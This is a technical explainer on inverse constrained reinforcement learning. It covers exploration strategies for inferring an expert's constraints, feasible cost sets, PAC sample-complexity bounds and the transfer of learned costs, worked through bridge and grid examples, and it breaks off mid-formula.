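# Exploration strategies for learning constraints from an expert with few samples

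## Learning rules from an expert's behaviour, and why exploration matters

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) methods infer unstated rules from the behaviour of someone who obeys them. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent, by trial and error, to earn as much reward as it can. In many tasks, the reward is easy to write down but the rules are not. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces the field with the example of a driver merging onto a highway. The driver should merge quickly, but the safe distance to the next car depends on speed, traffic and weather. An ICRL learner is given the reward, observes an expert who earns as much of it as the rules permit, and infers what the expert was avoiding.

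Observations take time to gather, and some are far more useful than others. The learner therefore has to decide where to go, what to try there, and when to ask the expert, which is an exploration problem. Yue, Li and Liu (2025), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two algorithms for this problem, BEAR and PCSE, and proved limits on how many interactions each one needs.

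*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Anwar, Malik and colleagues, uses a cartoon to illustrate the kind of inference involved. An agent has to cross a river to reach a goal, and it earns more reward the sooner it arrives. There are two bridges, and the expert takes the one with the longer route. The agent's simulator can't explain this choice because it leaves out the lion that sits on the short bridge in the real world. An agent trained on the reward alone would walk into the lion, but one that had also watched the expert could conclude that the short bridge is off limits, even without knowing about the lion.

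### The constrained decision problem

The standard model of such a task is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step the agent is in a state $s$ and picks an action $a$, and the environment moves it to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. These transition probabilities are also called the dynamics. Each state-action pair brings a reward $r(s,a)$ and a cost $c(s,a)$, a non-negative number that measures how much the pair uses up a limit. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks whatever comes later, so that a reward or cost $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value. The agent's task is then

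$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b .$$

The limit $b$ is the budget, which appears as α or ε in papers in the field. If $b=0$, the constraint is hard, and the agent may never enter a pair that carries a cost. If $b>0$, the constraint is soft, and the agent may sometimes enter such pairs as long as the expected total cost stays within the budget.

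Three more quantities describe how good a state or an action is. The value $V_r^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected total discounted reward from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$. The action value $Q_r^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same total when the agent first takes action $a$ and only then follows $\pi$. Writing $\pi^E$ for the expert's policy, the reward advantage of an action is

$$A_r(s,a) = Q_r^{\pi^E}(s,a) - V_r^{\pi^E}(s),$$

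which is how much more reward the action earns than the expert's own choice in that state, if the agent follows the expert afterwards. Putting $c$ in place of $r$ gives the corresponding quantities for cost.

Some made-up numbers for the bridges show how the reward advantage can reveal a cost. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. From the foot of the short bridge, the goal is three moves away over the bridge and six by the detour, which the expert takes. The reward comes with the last move, so the short way is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and the detour $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. If the expert, once on the short bridge, would walk on to the goal, then stepping onto it has a reward advantage of $0.81 - 0.59 = 0.22$. A policy that crossed there would get more reward than the expert. But the expert already gets as much reward as the budget allows, so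 that policy must exceed the budget, and something about the crossing must carry a cost.

As Yue, Li and Liu put it, a policy that earns more reward than the expert must break a constraint, while one that earns the same or less may or may not. If there were a third bridge, longer than the expert's, the expert would avoid it whether or not it was forbidden, so the expert's behaviour wouldn't show whether a rule against it existed.

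### What the learner knows, and three ways of getting data

The learner knows the reward function and, in the usual formulation, the budget. Much of the older work on learning from experts instead tries to recover the reward. Liu and colleagues justify assuming a known reward because many combinations of rewards and constraints explain the same behaviour, and fixing the reward removes part of the ambiguity. Anwar and colleagues give a more practical reason. Most tasks involve doing one thing while avoiding certain others, and the first part is usually easy to encode.

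The learner does not know the transition probabilities, the expert's policy or the cost function. It can estimate the first two by sampling, but it never observes a cost signal, so it has to deduce the cost function from the reward, the transition probabilities and the expert's policy. Errors in its estimates of the last two carry over into the rule it infers.

How hard this is depends on how the learner gets its data. In the most restrictive case, it has only recorded demonstrations. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024), a paper on recovering rewards, describes the usual setup, in which the learner receives a dataset of expert trajectories in advance, possibly with a second dataset collected by another policy, and typically has no further interaction. In the bridge example, the expert's recorded walks never touch the short bridge, so they lack two things the calculation above needed: how the bridge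 behaves when walked on and what the expert would do once on it.

The other extreme is the generative model, a simulator that returns a next state for any state-action pair the learner queries, even if the learner has not reached that state. This makes theory easier, and a natural baseline is to sample every pair equally often. In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) considered access to such a simulator an unrealistic assumption for many applications, since a real agent starts in a particular state and has to follow a path to learn about it.

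Their own setting, which Yue, Li and Liu apply to constraints, lies in between. The learner starts from an initial state, moves by its own actions, records where each action leads and, in each state it visits, asks what the expert would do. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes three forms of expert query: asking at arbitrary states, having the expert annotate a path the learner has travelled, and asking the expert to produce a whole trajectory. One answer per state may not be enough, because under a soft constraint the best policy sometimes mixes actions at random to use exactly the budget, and the learner then has to estimate the proportions.

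Giving up the generative model need not mean using many more samples. For the related problem of recovering a reward function, Lindner and colleagues proved that their travelling learner needs, in the worst case, about as many samples as one with a generative model. The need to query the expert is a more serious objection. *Offline Inverse RL* calls the assumption that a learner can steer its own exploration and query the expert anywhere "far from being realistic". Whether this rules out the approach depends on the application. An engineer may well be able to consult a human operator or an existing controller on demand, but nobody can question the drivers in an old traffic recording.

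### From fixed demonstrations to the choice of data

Most ICRL algorithms descend from the method in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019), which assumes that the learner already has the reward and the dynamics. The method models the expert as noisily optimal, so a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Forbidding a state or an action eliminates every trajectory that passes through it and makes the remaining ones more probable. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that eliminates the most probability without eliminating anything the expert did. Without further limits, that constraint would always forbid everything absent from the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding constraints one at a time, always choosing the one that eliminates the most remaining probability, and stopping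 once the gain in fit drops below a threshold.

They tested the method on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. The constraints it inferred agreed with the true ones, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right of the start, so an agent would hardly ever have made that move anyway and, as with the third bridge, its absence was no evidence of a rule. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the method matched the data closely but inferred many false constraints. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the space, though it missed some of the obstacle's cells and added three spurious ones. The method's formula is exact only for deterministic dynamics, and every demonstration has to obey the rules.

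Anwar and colleagues extended the approach to continuous spaces with unknown dynamics, where there are too many candidate constraints to check one by one. A neural network gives each state-action pair a score, near 1 if it seems permitted and near 0 if it seems forbidden. Training alternates between learning a policy that respects the current scores and lowering the scores of state-action pairs that appear in this policy's behaviour but not in the expert's. A penalty favours the smallest set of constraints that fits the expert's behaviour. On two simulated robots, the more complex with 113 state dimensions, agents learned to stay out of a forbidden region behind the starting point and reached the expert's level of reward.

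In the more telling test, Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraint learned on a four-legged "ant" robot to a simpler robot and to an ant with two disabled legs. Both again reached expert level. Constraints from two rival methods forbade so much that the new robots got less reward than an agent that ignored the constraints. Anwar and colleagues' method still relies on the deterministic formula, covers only hard constraints and needs a simulator to train in.

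Neither method involves choosing which data to collect. Scobee and Sastry's learner starts with the full dynamics, so it has nothing to explore. The learner of Anwar and colleagues does collect samples, but only by following its current policy, and no result establishes how many samples are enough. Yue, Li and Liu start from this gap, noting that it was unclear how efficient existing sampling strategies were.

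Some researchers have considered how to choose data. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that yields a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single guess, and the thesis *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning* lists active learning among the uses of that distribution. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presented an algorithm that picks start and goal points so that the expert's next demonstration reduces uncertainty about the constraint. This algorithm chooses what to request from the expert, but a learner in an unfamiliar environment also has to decide where to go itself.

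### How exploring for a rule differs from exploring for reward

An ordinary reinforcement learner explores to find out where the reward is. It gets feedback at every step and can stop visiting a region once it has enough evidence that the reward there is low. An ICRL learner already has the reward function, and the reward it collects while exploring does not matter because it gathers data with a different policy from the one it will eventually use. It needs to determine whether the expert's detour is evidence of a rule.

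Suppose that the short bridge is also rickety: it holds with probability $p$, and otherwise the agent falls into the river and earns nothing. Stepping onto it then has a reward advantage of $0.81p - 0.59$, which is positive only if $p$ is above about 0.729. Below that, a sensible expert would take the detour whether or not there was a lion. If the true $p$ is 0.95, a few dozen crossings are enough to show that it is above the threshold. If it is 0.75, the agent needs roughly 1,700 crossings before its estimate is two standard errors above the threshold. An efficient learner should therefore focus on actions whose reward advantage is close to zero, and spend little effort on those that are plainly better or worse than the expert's. This exploration may include breaking the rule it is trying to learn, which is a real drawback outside a simulator.

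Lindner and colleagues make the same point about inferring rewards, using the example of a human who would rather have the treasure than the carrot but recommends the path to the carrot because the treasure is so hard to reach. Constraints are harder to infer because the learner must also get the sign of the reward advantage right. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared inferring an explicit cost function with adding the rule to the reward as a correction term. The number of samples they proved sufficient is larger for the explicit cost function by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 100 when $\gamma = 0.9$, and they attribute the increase to estimating the reward advantage. Both numbers are upper bounds, so the gap in practice could be smaller. However, an explicit cost function is safer to transfer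 to a new environment, where a change in rewards or dynamics can cancel out a correction term.

### What a "probably approximately correct" guarantee promises

The guarantees in this field follow a pattern that goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable*, in which Valiant (1984) asked which classes of concepts a machine can learn in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps. A learner that works from random samples can't be guaranteed to be exactly right, and its samples may be unrepresentative. A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee allows for both. The user picks an accuracy ε, which is the largest tolerable error, and a failure probability δ. The error is then at most ε with probability at least $1-\delta$. In ICRL the error is a difference in total discounted cost. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95 in 100 runs of the whole procedure, on average, would have an error of at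 most 0.1.

The number of interactions that suffices for this is the sample complexity. For the baseline that samples every pair equally from a generative model, Yue, Wang and colleagues give the bound

$$n \le \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2 S A}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and the notation $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic terms, including the dependence on δ. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the bound. Moving γ from 0.9 to 0.95, which makes the agent look about twice as far ahead, multiplies it by roughly 64 through the sixth power alone. The factor σ depends on the scale of rewards and costs, and it grows as the smallest non-zero reward advantage shrinks, which is the rickety bridge with $p$ near 0.729. A bound of this kind states how many samples are enough, in the worst case and for finite state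 and action spaces. A learner may well succeed with far fewer.

Many cost functions explain the same detour, so the guarantee covers the whole set of them, called the feasible cost set, and does not promise to single out the lion. Every function that truly explains the expert must have a close counterpart among those the learner recovers, and every recovered function must be close to one that truly explains the expert. Lindner and colleagues, who use the same kind of criterion for rewards, compare these two conditions to recall and precision. Without the second condition, a learner could meet the requirement by returning every possible cost function.

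## Deciding what to recover: the set of constraints that explain the expert

Suppose an agent starts in state $s_0$ and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a hard constraint. The expert's route reaches the goal on the third step, so its return is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. A shortcut that reaches the goal on the first step has a return of 1.00, and a slow path that takes five steps has a return of $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$. Since the expert chose a route with a lower return than the shortcut, the shortcut must violate the constraint.

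The size of that cost is still unknown. With a budget of zero, a cost of 0.01 rules out the shortcut just as a cost of 10 does. The slow path, like the third bridge, might also have a cost. Many cost functions therefore explain the same behaviour, and watching this expert repeat this task would never show which one is correct.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues call constraint inference ill-posed for this reason in *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers* (2025). Earlier methods get a single answer by adding an assumption. Scobee and Sastry look for the smallest set of forbidden pairs, and Malik, Anwar and colleagues, who ran the tests on the ant robot, approximate this with a penalty. Zhao and colleagues object that the smallest set is intractable to find in a continuous space and that the penalty's result depends heavily on its weight. They add that even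 the true smallest set may not be the rule the expert was following. Their algorithm collects a varied set of constraints for the practitioner to choose from. To check a candidate, it uses a generative model to produce trajectories under that constraint and compares them with the expert's. After finding one that fits, it favours candidates that differ from those already in the set.

Recovering the set also has a theoretical advantage. Yue, Wang and colleagues point out that the number of samples needed then reflects the difficulty of the inference itself, because no extra restrictions are added to make the answer unique.

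### Three classes of state-action pair

In the 2024 preprint of their paper, Yue, Li and Liu describe the feasible cost set in two lemmas. One lemma sorts state-action pairs by whether the expert ever takes the action and, if not, by the sign of its reward advantage $A_r$. Each class has its own condition on cost, and a cost function belongs to the set if it meets the relevant condition at every pair. The conditions compare $Q_c(s,a)$, the total discounted cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the expert, with $V_c(s)$, the total discounted cost of following the expert from $s$.

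| Class | Which pairs | Condition | Cost of the pair if the constraint is hard | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-consistent | The expert takes the action | $Q_c = V_c$ | Zero | The expert's route |
| Constraint-violating | The expert never takes it, and $A_r > 0$ | $Q_c > V_c$ | Positive | The shortcut, $A_r = 0.19$ |
| Non-critical | The expert never takes it, and $A_r \le 0$ | $Q_c \le V_c$ | Zero | The slow path, $A_r \approx -0.154$ |

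An expert who obeys a hard constraint never incurs any cost, so $V_c$ and the cost of every action the expert takes are zero. An action with a positive advantage must carry a cost, for the same reason that the short bridge must.

Under a soft constraint, an expert with budget left over could take the shortcut with a small probability, stay within the budget and earn more reward on average. An optimal expert who never takes such an action must therefore have used the whole budget. The action must also have a higher cost than the expert's own choice, because otherwise switching to it would raise the reward at no extra cost.

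Yue, Li and Liu set the cost of non-critical pairs to zero because they want a minimal explanation, one that forbids no more than it has to. The expert's optimality does not require this, because under a hard constraint the expert's behaviour would remain optimal whatever the cost of the slow path. Choosing zero keeps arbitrary prohibitions out of the set, but it only means that the learner has no evidence against the pair, so an engineer who reads it as "safe" is relying on a convention.

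### The set as a formula

The other lemma gives the same set in explicit form:

$$c = A_r\,\zeta + (E - \gamma P)\,V_c .$$

Here $\zeta$ is a number for each state-action pair, and $E$ is an operator that copies a state's value to all the actions available there. Written out for a single pair, the formula is

$$c(s,a) = A_r(s,a)\,\zeta(s,a) + V_c(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V_c(s') .$$

The total cost of an action is its immediate cost plus the discounted cost of what comes after, so $c = Q_c - \gamma P V_c$. The conditions in the table amount to $Q_c = V_c + A_r\zeta$ for some non-negative $\zeta$, since multiplying the reward advantage by $\zeta$ keeps its sign. Substituting this into the first equation gives the formula.

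The term $A_r\zeta$ is the extra cost of deviating from the expert. It is zero for the expert's own actions, because their advantage is zero. For other actions, $\zeta$ is the extra cost per unit of extra reward if the action earns more than the expert's, and the cost saved per unit of reward given up if it earns less.

The term $(E - \gamma P)V_c$ spreads the expert's cost over time. Suppose the budget in the example were 0.5 and the expert used all of it. The expert might incur a cost of 0.5 on the first step, $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.556$ on the second, or $0.5/0.81 \approx 0.617$ on the third. All three have the same discounted total, and we cannot tell them apart from the expert's behaviour.

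With a hard constraint, $V_c$ is zero everywhere, so the second term disappears and the formula becomes $c = A_r\zeta$. The shortcut's cost is $0.19\,\zeta$, which must be positive, so $\zeta$ must be too. A cost of 1 corresponds to $\zeta \approx 5.3$ and a cost of 0.01 to $\zeta \approx 0.05$. For the slow path, the formula gives $-0.154\,\zeta$. Costs cannot be negative, so $\zeta$ must be zero wherever the advantage is negative.

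The preprint's proof requires $\zeta$ to be strictly positive everywhere, which would give the slow path a negative cost. Yue, Wang and colleagues require only that $\zeta$ be non-negative, which would allow the shortcut to have zero cost. To match the table, $\zeta$ must be positive where the advantage is positive and, for a hard constraint, zero where the advantage is negative.

With a soft constraint, $\zeta$ can also be positive on the slow path. If the expert's total cost is 0.5, the slow path's total is $0.5 - 0.154\,\zeta$, which stays non-negative for $\zeta$ up to about 3.2. But the conditions compare the expert with only one alternative at a time, which isn't enough when the budget is positive. Suppose the shortcut costs 0.6 in total, the expert's route 0.5 and the slow path 0.1, so that all the conditions hold. An agent that takes the shortcut with probability 0.8 and the slow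 path with probability 0.2 then has an expected cost of exactly 0.5 and an expected reward of about 0.93, above the expert's 0.81. The expert is therefore not optimal under this cost function, so the cost function does not belong in the set.

This went wrong because the slow path saves about 2.6 units of cost per unit of reward given up, while the shortcut adds only about 0.5 per unit gained, so combining them can raise total reward without raising total cost. Requiring that no lower-reward action have a larger $\zeta$ than any higher-reward one would prevent this. Hard constraints do not have this problem, since there is no cost budget to shift between actions.

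### Paths that earn the same as the expert's

Suppose a fourth route also reaches the goal on the third step, but passes a puddle on the left where the expert always passes it on the right. Its reward advantage is zero. In their preprint's informal explanation, Yue, Li and Liu count such a route as a violation because it differs from the expert's actions. But under their lemma the route is non-critical, and its cost is zero if the constraint is hard. They write on their 2025 poster that a policy with the same reward "may or may not" violate the constraint.

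The poster is right. An optimal expert with two equally good routes can pick one arbitrarily and always take it, so a route the expert never takes may still be legal. If that route is in fact forbidden, the lemma's zero does not match the true rule, even though it fully explains the expert's behavior.

The conclusion changes if the expert is noisily optimal, as Scobee and Sastry assume, and so takes equally rewarding routes equally often. If both routes were legal, the chance that ten demonstrations in a row would avoid the left-hand one is about one in a thousand, so seeing ten such demonstrations is good evidence for a rule against it. An unused route is evidence of a constraint only if the expert would sometimes have taken it had it been legal.

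### What the lemmas assume

The learner has to know the reward function. If the shortcut led through mud that took 0.2 off its reward, it would be worth 0.80 and have an advantage of −0.01. That lower reward would explain the expert's detour without a constraint. A learner that didn't know about the mud would wrongly infer that the shortcut was forbidden.

The expert also has to be optimal. The learner can't distinguish an expert who has never noticed the shortcut from one who is forbidden to use it, so it will forbid the shortcut in both cases. The opposite mistake, allowing a forbidden action, is more dangerous. It happens when the expert occasionally breaks a hard rule, because the condition on expert-consistent pairs then sets the cost of the forbidden action to zero. Yue, Wang and colleagues leave demonstrations from imperfect experts to future work.

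If the constraint is soft, the expert must also be deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in a given state. This is a serious restriction because the best policy under a soft constraint often mixes actions. For example, suppose a state has a fast action with reward 1 and cost 1, and a slow action with reward 0.8 and cost 0, under a budget of 0.5. The best policy takes each action with probability 0.5, for an average reward of 0.9 and an average cost of 0.5. Since the expert takes both actions, the lemma would require both to have a total cost of 0.5. Their true costs are 1 and 0, so the lemma would exclude the true cost function from the set.

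For a hard constraint, the proof also relies on the expert's policy being able to avoid all cost from every state, including states the expert never enters. A car travelling too fast to stop before a tree violates this assumption, because the driver's mistake was to enter a state from which the crash was unavoidable. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) concludes that the constraint inferred in such cases covers all the states from which failure is inevitable (the "backward reachable tube" of the title), rather than the failure itself. A planner for the same car needs this constraint, but it would be too strict for a car with better brakes and too lenient for one with worse brakes.

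### A simpler target: correcting the reward

A learner could avoid much of this by looking for a correction term $\Delta r$ instead of a separate cost function. The term must make the expert optimal for the corrected reward $r + \Delta r$ with no constraint. In the example, a correction of −0.2 on the shortcut lowers its value to 0.80, just below the expert's 0.81.

Yue, Wang and colleagues explain that learning an explicit cost function usually involves three nested optimisations: over the cost function, over a multiplier that converts cost into units of reward, and over the policy. A correction term combines the cost and the multiplier into a single quantity, which removes one of these optimisations. Its requirements are also weaker, because it only has to make the expert's actions optimal under the corrected reward, whatever the signs of the reward advantages. This is why it needs fewer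 samples, as mentioned earlier.

The weakness appears when the agent applies what it has learned in a new environment. If the goal there is worth 2, the corrected shortcut is worth 1.8 and the expert's route 1.62, so the agent takes the shortcut. Yue, Wang and colleagues work through a similar case on a grid of two by five cells with a discount factor of 0.7. The goal, worth 10, lies straight ahead of the start, with a forbidden cell in between. With a correction of −3 on that cell, entering it is worth 1.9 and stepping aside is worth 2.401, so the agent steps aside. In the new environment, the goal is worth 20 and moves from four of the cells have become unreliable. Entering the forbidden cell is now worth 6.8 and stepping aside only 4.046, so the agent enters it. Doubling the reward alone would have led to the same choice, because stepping aside would then have been worth 4.802, still less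 than 6.8.

A large enough penalty, such as −1,000 on the forbidden cell, would keep the agent out in both environments. A penalty that no reward can outweigh is in effect a hard constraint. But to set one, the designer would have to know in advance how much reward any future environment might offer, and the expert's behaviour in the old environment can be explained without a penalty that large.

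### When a learned cost keeps the agent safe elsewhere

For an explicit cost function and a hard constraint, Yue, Wang and colleagues proved a guarantee that does not depend on the size of the rewards. It applies to pairs that are constraint-violating in both environments, meaning they would earn more than the expert's choice in each. If the estimation error is small enough, every cost function the learner recovers assigns these pairs a positive cost, so an agent with a budget of zero cannot choose them.

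The guarantee is limited because the learner recovers only a minimal set of constraints. Suppose the slow path was always forbidden, and a landslide closes the expert's route in the new environment. The slow path may now be the best remaining option, but the learner has given it a cost of zero because it was non-critical before. The guarantee doesn't cover this path because it didn't count as constraint-violating in the old environment. An agent is therefore safest when the forbidden actions that are rewarding in the new task were also rewarding in the old one.

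Under a soft constraint, the guarantee does not hold even for the shared pairs. In a case that Yue, Wang and colleagues describe, the true cost of a cell is 1 and the learned cost is 0.85. Leaving aside a discount that is the same throughout, the budget is 0.8, so both costs rule out the path through the cell. In the new environment, a step towards the cell succeeds only 90% of the time. The path's learned expected cost falls to 0.765, which is within the budget, but its true expected cost is 0.9. Both 1 and 0.85 belong to the feasible cost set in the old environment, and the difference between them affects whether the path is allowed only in the new one. The guarantee does hold if the transition probabilities stay the same and the expert's old policy is still optimal. Changes in reward alone have no direct effect on a learned cost.

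Safety alone would be easy to transfer, since an agent that forbids everything the expert didn't do is safe and often useless. Yue, Wang and colleagues therefore also bound how much performance a transferred cost function can lose. They assume that the true cost is the same in both environments, that every permitted state keeps a minimum probability of being visited, and that the agent earns a bonus for acting randomly. The loss is then at most

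$$\varepsilon = \frac{2}{\eta}\max\left\{\frac{d_1^2 \sin^2\theta}{2},\; \frac{2\varepsilon_1}{\sigma_R}\right\}.$$

Here $d_1$ is the error in the recovered cost, $\theta$ measures how far apart the two sets of transition probabilities are, $\varepsilon_1$ is the loss under the new rewards but the old transitions, and the other two symbols are constants. As expected, the bound is smaller when the environments are more similar and the costs more accurate, but it is too loose to give a useful numerical estimate. The constant $\sigma_R$ contains the factor $\exp(-2R/((1-\gamma)\alpha))$, where $R$ is the largest corrected reward and $\alpha$ is the weight of the randomness bonus. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = \alpha = 1$, this factor is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, so $\varepsilon_1$ would have to be tiny for the bound to guarantee anything.

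Their experiments used four grids of seven by seven cells, each with a source environment for learning and a target environment for testing. In the sources, the goal was worth 1 and the agent moved at random 5% of the time. In the targets, the goal was worth 2, 7, 7 and 15, and the agent moved at random 10% of the time. The correction term converged faster in the sources, as the theory predicts, but in the targets it led to policies that entered forbidden cells. With the learned cost functions, violations in the targets fell to zero and rewards approached the expert's.

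Rewards 7 or 15 times as large are a severe test for a correction term. In a separate experiment with a soft constraint, Yue, Wang and colleagues tested smaller increases, raising the goal's reward step by step from 1 to 2 and leaving the transition probabilities unchanged. The correction term kept the agent safe up to 1.4 but failed from 1.6 onwards, while the cost function kept it safe throughout.

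The change was much smaller in the test on a simulated two-legged robot, the "half-cheetah", which must not run backwards past a certain point. The target environment scaled the rewards by only 1.1 and added some noise to the robot's observations. Both methods learned from recorded demonstrations. The correction term was again learned faster in the source but failed to prevent violations in the target, where the cost function did better. The test used three random seeds and changed the rewards and the noise together, so we can't tell which change caused the failure.

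## Turning visit counts into an error bound on the constraint

A learner computes the feasible cost set from estimates of the transition probabilities and the expert's policy, so its result will differ from the true set. It needs a bound on this difference to decide where to explore and when to stop. Yue, Li and Liu therefore give each state-action pair a number $C_k(s,a)$ that bounds the error in that pair's cost after $k$ rounds of exploration. This bound shrinks as the learner visits the pair.

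The method comes from research on recovering rewards. In *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) worked out how errors in the same two estimates affect a recovered reward function. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) credits them with the first analysis of how many samples it takes to estimate a feasible set. Lindner and colleagues then removed the need for a generative model, and Yue, Li and Liu replaced rewards with costs. Using costs brings the reward advantage into the calculation, which causes most of the new difficulty. The formulas and proofs discussed here come from the October 2024 preprint, which Yue, Li and Liu revised before publication.

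### Counting transitions and expert answers

The learner estimates the transition probabilities and the expert's policy as simple proportions:

$$\hat P(s'|s,a)=\frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}, \qquad \hat\pi^E(a|s)=\frac{N^E(s,a)}{N(s)} .$$

$N(s)$ counts the learner's visits to $s$, $N(s,a)$ the times it took action $a$ there, and $N(s,a,s')$ the times this led to $s'$. If 38 of 40 steps onto the rickety bridge succeed, the estimated probability that it holds is 0.95. $N^E(s,a)$ counts how often the expert answered "$a$" when asked about $s$. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) keeps this count separate from the learner's own.

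The preprint's formula for the expert's policy has $N(s,a)$, the number of times the learner took the action, in the numerator, where the count of the expert's answers should be. Lindner and colleagues' formula does the same. This is probably a slip of notation, since both papers describe collecting the expert's answers, but a program that followed the formula literally would fail. Suppose a learner tries each of eight actions ten times in some state, and the expert answers "detour" all 80 times. The correct estimate gives the detour a probability of 1. The preprint's formula gives every action 1/8, so the expert appears to take all of them. Under a hard constraint, they would all get a cost of zero, and the learner would conclude that nothing is forbidden. The 2025 poster by Yue, Li and Liu still describes both estimates as coming from visitation counts, so anyone implementing the method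 should check that the program keeps separate tables for the learner's actions and the expert's answers.

The expert's policy is usually easier to learn than the transitions. As Metelli and colleagues point out, one query per state is enough if the expert is deterministic. The lemmas on the feasible cost set already require a deterministic expert when the constraint is soft. When the constraint is hard, an optimal expert randomizes only among actions that earn equal reward, so following any action it returns gives the right reward values. For the transitions, even a thousand crossings leave some uncertainty about how often the bridge holds.

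### From two estimates to an error in cost

Take any cost function in the true set, $c = A_r\zeta + (E-\gamma P)V_c$. To find a close counterpart in the estimated set, keep the same $\zeta$ and $V_c$ and put in the estimated advantage and transitions:

$$\hat c = \hat A_r\,\zeta + (E-\gamma \hat P)\,V_c .$$

Subtracting one from the other cancels $EV_c$ and leaves

$$|c-\hat c| \;\le\; |A_r-\hat A_r|\,\zeta \;+\; \gamma\,\big|(P-\hat P)\,V_c\big| .$$

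This is the error propagation lemma. The first term is the error in the reward advantage, which $\zeta$ converts from units of reward into units of cost. The second term is the error in predicting the expert's later costs, and it is zero if the constraint is hard.

The constructed $\hat c$ may not be a valid cost function. For example, if the true advantage is 0.1, the estimated advantage is −0.02 and the true cost is 1, then $\zeta = 10$ and $\hat c = -0.2$. Metelli and colleagues noticed the same problem in the 2021 proof for rewards, where the constructed reward can fall outside its permitted range, and fixed it by modifying the construction. For a hard constraint, it is enough to clip $\hat c$ at zero and at the maximum cost, which only moves it closer to $c$. A soft constraint needs more care because changing the cost of an expert action also changes $V_c$ in every state that leads to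 it.

The error in the advantage has two sources, and a second lemma separates them:

$$|A_r-\hat A_r| \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\big|(\hat P-P)\hat V_r\big| \;+\; \frac{\gamma(1+\gamma)}{1-\gamma}\big|(\pi^E-\hat\pi^E)PV_r\big| .$$

The first part comes from errors in the estimated transitions. These errors distort both the action value and the state value, which is why the factor of 2 appears. The second part comes from errors in the estimate of the expert's policy, and in this form it assumes that rewards depend only on the state. Both parts contain $1/(1-\gamma)$ because the same error can recur at every later step.

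Yue, Li and Liu apply this inequality to each pair separately, which is not valid. Suppose the bridge has two planks, and the learner has stepped onto the first a thousand times but never onto the second. It can accurately predict where the first step leads, so the right-hand side for that step is practically zero. But the advantage of stepping onto the bridge also depends on whether the second plank holds, and the learner has no data on that. The inequality does hold if both sides use the largest error over all pairs. Metelli and colleagues' bound for rewards doesn't have this problem, because the error in a pair's reward depends only on the transitions from that pair and on the expert's choice there.

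### From visits to probabilities

The remaining step is to bound the errors in the two estimates by the number of visits. Yue, Li and Liu use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. If a quantity always lies in a range of width $w$, the average of $N$ independent draws differs from its true mean by more than $t$ with probability at most $2\exp(-2Nt^2/w^2)$. In this case the quantity is the value of the next state, which lies between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single step. This gives

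$$\big|(\hat P-P)V_r\big| \;\le\; \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{2N}}, \qquad \ell=\log\frac{36\,S A\,N^2}{\delta} .$$

The logarithm appears because the bound must hold for all $SA$ pairs and at every stage of the exploration. The proof uses six such inequalities, each of which fails with probability at most $\delta/6$. Cutting $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.0005 adds only about 4.6 to $\ell$, which is around 50 in the example below.

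Hoeffding's inequality requires a value function that is fixed before the data arrive, but the proof also applies it to value functions computed from the same data, and the feasible cost set contains many different functions $V_c$. For rewards, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli handle this by bounding the total error in the transition probabilities, which covers every value function at once. They also proved a lower bound on the number of samples needed to estimate the whole set of rewards, which contains $\log(1/\delta)+S$ rather than $\log(1/\delta)$ alone. With $S = 49$ states, a similar repair would raise the required visits by less than a factor of two.

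### The bound and what drives it

Putting the pieces together gives the bound for each pair,

$$C_k(s,a)=\min\left\{\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{2N}},\; C_{\max}\right\}, \qquad \sigma=\frac{\gamma\, C_{\max}\left(\dfrac{R_{\max}(3+\gamma)}{\min^+|A_r|}+(1-\gamma)\right)}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

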